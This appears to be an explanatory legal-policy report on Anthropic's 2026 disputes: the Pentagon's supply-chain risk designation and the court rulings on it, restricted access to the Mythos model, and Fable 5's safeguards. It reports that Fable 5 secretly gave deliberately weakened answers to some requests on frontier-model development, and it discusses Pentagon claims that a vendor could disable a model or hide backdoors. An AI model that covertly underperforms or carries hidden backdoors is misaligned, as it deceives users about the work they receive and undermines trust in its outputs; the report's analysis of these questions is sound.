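On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict.

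The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies could still use Claude, and contractors could use it for other customers.

### The Pentagon's case

The written justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that an AI model is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, questioned Claude's use in an operation and aired the dispute in the press.

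Michael repeated the claim about combat in a court declaration on March 17, but a second declaration a week later dealt only with updates to the model. By the summer the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

The memo also contains a better argument, which does not depend on sabotage. Nobody can inspect a model's weights and see everything it will refuse to do, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow values that Anthropic chooses. Tests can miss a rare refusal, and soldiers might then discover it in the middle of an operation. A careful buyer could worry about that without thinking Anthropic dishonest. But the same is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than the others.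 The government considered Anthropic different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

The Pentagon also said that ordinary purchasing powers would not solve the problem, because it could stop buying Claude directly and still receive it inside a contractor's product. That is a real gap, though Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention it. She pointed out that existing rules restrict contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has debarred. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, so they might not have kept out every version of Claude.

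The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to replace a supplier, but less clearly a reason to call the supplier a security risk, and it is no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its own accounting.

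### Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The contractor boycott was the easiest issue because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government argued instead that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that Hegseth had issued the order in unqualified terms and never withdrawn it, and that law firms had been warning clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyer had also refused at an earlier hearing to agree to an injunction against the boycott.

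The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against a company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government would still win if it proved it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had risen. Lin also thought it telling that officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process.

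The government answered that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the Pentagon had worked with the two limits for years without calling them a security risk, and did so only after the dispute became public. Second, the government had told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contract rights. She took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

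The second reason is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which implied that he would not designate Anthropic if it gave in. He also made the threat two days before Amodei published his refusal, although the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. Lin's finding is much stronger for Trump's ban and the boycott, which did nothing to get the Pentagon a better contract and extended far beyond the Pentagon's own systems.

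The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when an agency manages its own contractors. Lin held that the test did not fit measures this broad and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

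A due process claim over harm to reputation requires that the government also took away something the claimant had a legal right to. In a 1971 case, officials in Wisconsin posted a woman's name as an excessive drinker and barred shops from selling her liquor. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first. Lin reasoned that the government had likewise done both to Anthropic by calling it an adversary and making it ineligible for federal work.

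She relied heavily on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company, and the court held that Hesai was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon made the listing final. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it did not learn the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained at once that it has no way to switch Claude off. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is hard to see why it could not wait a few weeks for a reply.

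Lin held that § 3252, which covers risks from an "adversary", is about covert acts and hacking. The Senate report on the 2010 law described counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Lin wrote that the statute would place no real limit on the Pentagon if a supplier became an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

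**Procedure.** Congress built several checks into § 3252, and the Pentagon skipped or hollowed out most of them:

- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any.
- His six letters to congressional committees were supposed to discuss those measures and did not.
- Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

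Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth didn't sign the designation until Tuesday. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably written its reasons to fit a decision it had already made. Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after Hegseth signed, and by April officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos.

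The government won one claim outright, because Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the power to order a ban across all agencies. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's order and granted a permanent injunction, but repeated that the Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and use another vendor. Calvert (2026), a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, drew the lesson for officials in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticizing both the flimsy security allegations and the hostile posts.

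### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The appeals court reviewed only the § 4713 designation. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In September, Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

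In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

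Lin had looked at much of the same history, including the trouble the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had with the commercial model, and found little in it to support the Pentagon's judgment. The majority gave that judgment more weight because the question involved national security.

Anthropic argued that § 4713 is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must mean harm to be a supply-chain risk. The majority disagreed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reasoning. The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes motive, and the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does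 it".

Under these definitions of the statute's terms, Anthropic manipulates its product's design so as to deny a function when it trains Claude to decline a task, because it skillfully arranges the design in order not to allow a certain use. This is true even if Anthropic's reasons are admirable and everyone knows about them.

The text offers some support for the majority's reading. The 2018 law uses "any person" and "manipulate" where the 2010 law uses "an adversary" and "subvert", which suggests that Congress wanted something broader. The word "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, and someone can extract data without malice.

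But the same definitions would cover a program that stops working when its license expires. Courts usually read a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those include sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Even on the majority's reading, the Pentagon must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But if almost any restriction can be a supply-chain risk, those findings become the main limit on the power, and courts review them with considerable deference.

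Henderson's dissent dealt only with this definition. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the Pentagon's "sterilized definition", a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty".

Her objection is strongest for a limit that exists only in a contract. The ban on mass surveillance in the Pentagon's contract did not affect what the Pentagon could do with Claude, because Anthropic could neither see a violation nor stop one. A refusal trained into the model does have an effect. The majority's evidence is mostly about trained restrictions, while the dispute that led to the designation was about contract clauses.

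**The constitutional claims** failed too. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows notice after the fact when the need is urgent. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider and filed a second petition after receiving its answer in June. The court rejected both petitions together.

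On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. But Anthropic's support for regulation was only part of the speech at issue. Lin's finding was about the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which is much harder to separate from the refusal.

### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes. Lin decided what "adversary" means in § 3252, and that word does not appear in the § 4713 definition. A judge could accept both readings and conclude that Hegseth had used one law that applied and one that didn't.

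The two courts do disagree about the Constitution, but less than the headlines suggested. Lin ruled on the ban, the boycott and the designation together, and considered the insults that accompanied them. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on Anthropic's exclusion from one department's supply chain. It did not hold that Trump could ban Anthropic from every agency or that Hegseth could order a boycott. But the same official issued both designations on the same day, largely based on the same memo. Lin found that this official was punishing speech and had no urgent reason to skip advance notice, while the D.C. Circuit found that the matter was a contract dispute and that the notice was adequate.

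In practice, the rulings favor the Pentagon within its own systems and Anthropic almost everywhere else. Lin's decision on § 3252 does little for the company in Pentagon systems while the § 4713 exclusion stands. Her rulings on the ban and the boycott probably help it more, because they protect its sales to civilian agencies and to contractors' commercial businesses.

That protection is limited because other agency heads also have the § 4713 power. If several of them made their own findings, Anthropic could lose much of the federal market, and each challenge would go to the D.C. Circuit. An agency that did this merely to carry out Trump's order would run into Lin's injunction, but one that could cite its own bad experience with Claude would have a better chance in court.

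### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

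About a week later, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, backed the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, which requires a majority vote of the active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this petition has a good chance because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Granting it would normally cancel the September judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

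The government appealed the March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit. As of August, that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final decision has since replaced the injunction, so the government would normally need a new appeal to challenge the decision. The Washington case was still open in mid-November, so the parties had not settled it by then.

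### What a vendor can now do

Declining a Pentagon contract remains the safest way to refuse. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both dealt with a company whose product was already inside military systems, and even AFPI accepts that a company may turn down government business. Leaving the DPA aside, the main complication is that a lab may not control where its model ends up. If a contractor has built the model into something the Pentagon uses, the Pentagon could exclude the model under § 4713. A lab that never wanted military customers would lose little revenue, though its other customers might not like the supply-chain risk label.

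Insisting on limits has become much riskier. Suppose a satellite company licenses its images to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody use them to track journalists, and can cut off the feed if someone does. Before September, most lawyers would have expected the Pentagon to negotiate or buy its images elsewhere. If Henderson has described the majority's rule correctly, the Pentagon could now also bar its contractors from using the company's images in their work for the department. The Pentagon would have to call the condition unreasonable and find that nothing milder would protect national security, but it would not need to show that the company meant any harm.

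The threat of a designation may matter more than the exclusion itself. A company that expects to lose one contract can weigh the lost revenue against its principles. If it could also lose the business of every contractor that does similar work for the Pentagon, it is more likely to give way, and nobody outside will hear about it. The timing of a demand also matters, because a vendor that states its limits before the first sale risks only that sale, while one that has spent two years becoming useful to the military has far more to lose.

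Contractors have a related problem, since they didn't write the lab's terms and can't settle its disputes. Several trade associations told Lin that the measures against Anthropic had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members would have to redesign products to keep their Pentagon work, and had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped produce. CCIA warned that the September ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial technology firm that wants to sell to the national security agencies. A cautious contractor now has a reason to build on models from labs that accept "any lawful use", even if it thinks Claude is better.

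Public criticism is still protected speech. Lin said so directly, and the D.C. Circuit did not suggest that the Pentagon may exclude a company for its opinions. But retaliation is hard to prove. Anthropic had two furious posts and a memo that complained about the press as evidence, and it still lost on this point in the D.C. Circuit. The next official who wants to punish a critic can avoid leaving such evidence by writing only about contract terms. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms and was excluded after criticizing it would have a fairly straightforward retaliation claim. If a company refuses a term and explains why in public, as Anthropic did, the government can say it acted because of the refusal rather than the criticism.

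## Withholding the strongest models and limiting what they do: Mythos and Fable 5 (April to June 2026)

In April 2026, while fighting its exclusion from Pentagon systems, Anthropic offered its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organizations it had selected. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the next Mythos model. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass some requests to a weaker model and to give worse answers to others without telling the user. Many AI researchers were furious about the secrecy, and Anthropic ended it within two days but kept the restriction.

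### Choosing who gets Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, including thousands that nobody had known about. That ability can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Anthropic wanted the people who defend important software to use the model first.

Attackers can exploit known flaws because many computers stay unpatched long after such flaws are disclosed. In one of Anthropic's later tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

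The access program, Project Glasswing, began on April 7. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in credits.

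On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, a company that writes control software for hundreds of water utilities would take priority over any single utility. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

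This left out most of the organizations that might have wanted Mythos. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare and communications, so most organizations in those industries waited at least eight weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the June successor, but its job was to evaluate the model, not to use it to protect British networks.

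Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations to need tools this strong. Many of those left out may never have received a formal refusal. In June, Anthropic was still adding partners in batches, in consultation with the US government. It was still planning a program that would let security organizations apply more systematically.

OpenAI would not necessarily have served them either. Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Restricting access was not a new idea at OpenAI. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's 2019 launch of GPT-2, when OpenAI promoted the model's dangers. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Mythos's ability to break into computers is a more serious danger than GPT-2's ability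 to write passable paragraphs.

### Did anyone left out have a legal claim?

A bank that wanted Mythos and didn't get it may have been at a disadvantage against JPMorganChase, but it probably could not bring a refusal-to-deal claim because it does not compete with Anthropic. A hospital probably could not sue Anthropic either if hackers used a flaw that Mythos would have found, because American law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy.

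The bank would have a better case if JPMorganChase had helped to keep it out. An agreement between a supplier and one customer to exclude that customer's competitors can violate the Sherman Act. But Anthropic said it made the selection itself, and it based the choice on how much damage an attack could do. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI may each restrict their cybersecurity models, even if each knows what the other is doing, but they take a legal risk if they agree on whom to exclude.

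Companies that sell security software are in a stronger position, because some of them do compete with Anthropic. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. At first it used models that anyone could buy. By September it ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to every Claude Enterprise customer, while a company with a competing scanner had to pass Anthropic's vetting to use the same model directly. This looks like what Hovenkamp calls a secondary refusal, with the scanner as the second product.

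The claim would probably still fail under current law. Anthropic never sold Mythos to unvetted security companies and then stopped, and it chose two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as launch partners. It also has a good reason to treat the scanner differently, since a tool that suggests patches for a customer's own code is harder to misuse than the model behind it. Any monopoly might also be brief, since Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months.

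Foreign governments have no general right to buy from an American company. The European Commission has the closest thing to one. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission request access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. But the Commission could not use this power to have Mythos search the Commission's own networks for flaws, and the power does not give European banks any access.

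### One model under two names

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, 40% of what Mythos Preview had cost.

Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage process for cybersecurity. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block them. The detector has to use little compute because it runs on every conversation, while the second model can be slower and more thorough.

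When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or detected an attempt at distillation, Anthropic's apps sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-strongest model, and notified the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason by default, but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

The filters were deliberately broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. One reason was that Mythos 5 did well at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill could help someone design a treatment or a dangerous virus. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in Timothy Lee's newsletter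 Understanding AI, reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives an early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. How much a customer lost depended heavily on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, safeguards interrupted about 21% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so the safeguards removed more than two-thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

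### The hidden limit

Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help developing frontier models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed data to a model during its main training), infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. When Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, Fable 5 itself still answered, but Anthropic had made it worse at the task and did not tell the user.

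According to the original system card, Anthropic could weaken the model by modifying the prompt before the model processed it, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction, or slightly adjusting its weights. In early prototypes, the weakening caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic estimated that the final version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The 0.03% figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% of sessions that involved a fallback, because one session can contain many requests.

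Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction, saying it worried about helping other developers build dangerous AI systems faster without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the companies it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break those terms. A classifier avoids one weakness of the ownership rule, because Anthropic does not need to know who is behind an account if it can recognize the task.

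Secrecy also had a practical purpose. A hidden filter can be much narrower because users can't tell when they have triggered it. If they can tell, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so Anthropic has to make the filter broader, and it blocks more harmless requests. One user joked after the change that Fable would help with research only if the prompt left out the word "improve".

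The 0.03% estimate reassured few people. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov pointed out that the figure measured how often the filter was triggered, not how often it was triggered by mistake, and that nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Code that splits training across several computers looks much the same whether the result is a frontier model or a small model for a company's own product. An engineer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the problem was hard, the prompt was poor or the filter had intervened.

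In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's wish to keep competitors from using the model this way but thought the secrecy was a serious mistake. He argued that if 3% of requests came from people worried about sabotage, that would do far more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests. This seems right, because the damage from a hidden limit depends on how many people suspect it, which can be many times the number it affects.

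### The reversal and what remains

Critics found the paragraph within hours of launch. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology but asked why Anthropic had not used a visible one for AI research too (Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

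By the end of June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic had agreed to make its filter on requests about frontier model development visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would see a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible filter would catch more harmless requests while the company improved its classifiers.

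The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction entirely (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic kept it partly because its terms prohibit using the model to build competitors.

Two days later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response to a government order. Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic admitted would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often.

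Anthropic has since loosened some of the limits. Fable 5.1, released in September, can search source code for security flaws, but it has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The current version, Fable 5.2, still automatically switches to another model when it receives a restricted request. The restriction on frontier model development, which is now visible, apparently also remains, since Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a refusal.

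Organizations can now apply for access to Mythos and receive an answer, though Anthropic still makes the decision. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to one verification program and life scientists to another.

### The complaint that Anthropic withheld a capability

The critics made three separate complaints. Some objected that Fable 5 would not fully help with certain work, some that Anthropic hid this limit, and some that Anthropic kept the full model for its own research. A customer might care about only one of these complaints, and the law treats them very differently.

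Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the withholding. He argued that concentrating these capabilities would slow science, including research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He may be right, but it would be hard to base a lawsuit on that harm.

Consumer deception law does not require a seller to include every feature it could. Anthropic announced the cybersecurity and biology limits on launch day and measured Fable 5's published scores with the safeguards on. A biologist who bought access after reading the announcement had been warned that many questions would go to Opus 4.8.

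A contract claim has the same weakness, because the customer bought a model with safeguards. Software contracts rarely promise that a filter will never make mistakes, even silly ones like the downgrade over "What is protein?" A dispute over billing is more promising. According to its documentation, Anthropic charges for biology requests refused before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests refused at that stage. A customer charged for thousands of harmless biology requests that were refused might reasonably object, though the documentation discloses the charge.

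A rival lab that wanted Fable 5's help with model training would face the same problems under competition law that Windsurf would have faced, including Anthropic's lack of monopoly power. It also could not point to an earlier arrangement, because Anthropic had never sold a Mythos-class model for that purpose.

### The complaint that Anthropic hid the limit

Hiding the limit created much more legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Since 1983, its policy has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

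Anthropic's best defense is that it disclosed the policy in the system card. But the disclosure was on page 13 of 319, and the launch announcement, which many more customers would have read, left it out. The announcement listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas the new classifiers covered. It also said that in sessions with no fallback, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". A session with hidden weakening involved no fallback unless another request was flagged, so the statement was wrong for the customers the policy affected.

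Anthropic could answer that "effectively" leaves room for an exception covering 0.03% of traffic. That reading is reasonable for an accountant, who would never encounter the exception. But when a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. For an engineer writing software to train models, the exception might cover a whole day's work.

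The FTC brought a similar case against AT&T in 2014. AT&T had sold "unlimited" data plans and then drastically slowed the connections of customers who used a lot of data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $60 million and to disclose such limits prominently. The settlement still let AT&T slow connections if it clearly told customers about the limits.

A good reason for a limit does not excuse hiding it. In 2017 Apple admitted that its software slowed iPhones with worn batteries to prevent them from suddenly shutting off. Most owners would have wanted to avoid the shutdowns, but those who didn't know about the slowdown might have bought a new phone when they only needed a new battery. Apple later agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. An engineer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer from Fable 5 could likewise waste days fixing the wrong problem.

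Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but California's unfair competition law lets people sue if they lost money because of a deceptive practice. California courts have been reluctant to let large companies use that law for disputes about contracts they negotiated, so an individual programmer or a small startup would have a better chance. Either would struggle to prove that the filter had affected them, because it left no visible sign. Anthropic's records might show whether it did, but the company promised to delete Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. A customer who wanted that evidence would have had to act by about the second week of July.

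**The contract** also gives a wrongly flagged customer a decent argument. Anthropic's standard terms require it to make reasonable efforts to give notice when it suspends a customer. Secretly weakening the answers has part of the effect of a suspension, but Anthropic gives no notice and still charges full price. mkotlikov compared this to a gas station that charges for premium and pumps regular.

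California law also requires the parties to a contract to act in good faith, but this duty cannot override what the contract expressly allows. A court would have little sympathy for a customer who really was building a competing model, because that customer would have broken the contract first, but a customer who was training a small model to sort its own invoices might well win.

A startup that sued would not win much. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a startup that spent $2,000 on answers no better than Opus's could claim to have overpaid by about $1,000. The standard terms limit damages, so it could not also recover lost profits. The FTC would have had little reason to pursue the matter, since the hidden filter operated for only a few days and Anthropic apologized and changed the policy.

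Hiding a limit can also violate competition law, but only if the seller has enough market power. In the 1990s Microsoft offered programmers tools for Java, a language meant to let the same program run on any operating system. Microsoft misled them into believing that programs written with its tools would run on any system, when some would run properly only on Windows. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that this deception illegally protected Microsoft's monopoly.

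A lab that secretly gave competitors bad engineering advice would be doing something similar, and arguably worse. But Microsoft had more than 95% of its market, while Anthropic's share was far smaller and its competitors could use their own models.

Disclosure resolves this complaint because the harm came from not knowing. Once the downgrade is visible, the engineer can appeal, use another lab's model or treat the answer as coming from Opus 4.8. Disclosure does not give the engineer Fable 5's help or change what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the model. It made the withholding worse in one respect, because Anthropic had to broaden the filter when making it visible. Someone who wanted only to get as much help as possible might therefore have preferred the secret version.

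### The complaint that Anthropic kept the full model for itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic, the leading lab, was using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use. He argued that if the danger is AI development moving too fast, Anthropic's own work adds to that danger and increases the company's power over others.

Anthropic argues that other developers might not have adequate safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had also said that it would not pause on its own, because a slowdown that was not coordinated worldwide would let the least cautious developers catch up. This position is coherent, but it requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's judgment about its own safeguards, and a company that only wanted to protect its lead would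 have every reason to say the same thing. One heading in the revised system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which does not help Anthropic's case that safety was the main reason.

Deception law and contract law offer little help here. Anthropic did not say it would refrain from using its own model for research, and the system card describes its employees' extensive use of Mythos 5. Ordinary customer contracts don't promise buyers access to everything the seller's staff can use.

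Competition law is relevant here, but it mostly favors Anthropic. A company may use its own inventions to improve its products, and under the Ninth Circuit's test, a seller's case is stronger if it has not sold the product to similar customers. Anthropic also limited Fable 5 by task rather than by customer, and it gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft for security work even though both develop competing models.

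Anthropic's safety reason would be a weaker defense if Anthropic became a monopolist or made an agreement with other labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule in which engineers agreed not to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense because it rested on the idea that competition itself was dangerous. A lab doesn't need that idea to defend a filter that stops people from making weapons, but the idea is harder to do without when the filter's purpose is to avoid helping competitors develop AI faster.

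Howard suggested instead that the lab with the top model agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else do so. He thought this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing, but the second-best lab could use the top model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop using its own model for this research, and the next lab could overtake it. The frontier would still advance, though perhaps more slowly and with power less concentrated.

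Under the proposal, the leading lab would also help its competitors overtake it. Few companies would do that voluntarily, and no American law requires it. Even the common carrier duties some people have proposed for AI would more naturally require a lab to serve others than to stop using its own model.

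## Proposals for a duty to serve (January to August 2026)

Windsurf had no good antitrust claim when Anthropic cut it off in 2025. In 2026 several writers proposed rules that would protect companies in its position. The mildest would stop a lab from discriminating among its customers. The broadest would make labs common carriers, required to serve everyone and to let customers do anything lawful with a model's answers.

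### From equal treatment to common carriage

The most detailed proposal, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), came out in January from a policy group at Vanderbilt University. It includes sample language for a neutrality rule barring "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The rule would cover price, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new model versions. For example, a lab that sold its newest model to ten makers of legal software could not make an eleventh wait six months because the lab had launched its own legal tool or had invested in one of the ten. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, the lab could still charge more for faster service if it treated everyone who bought that service alike.

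Under the draft, a lab also could not favor its affiliates when computing capacity runs short, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app's confidential business information to compete with it. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It could still turn away companies that are controlled by a foreign adversary or that appear on certain government sanctions and security lists.

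Ramzanali and Rajan also want labs to be able to act against fraud, crime and security threats, but they worded that exception wrongly. Under their wording, nothing in the bill requires a lab to protect against malicious activity, when they evidently meant that nothing in the bill prevents a lab from doing so.

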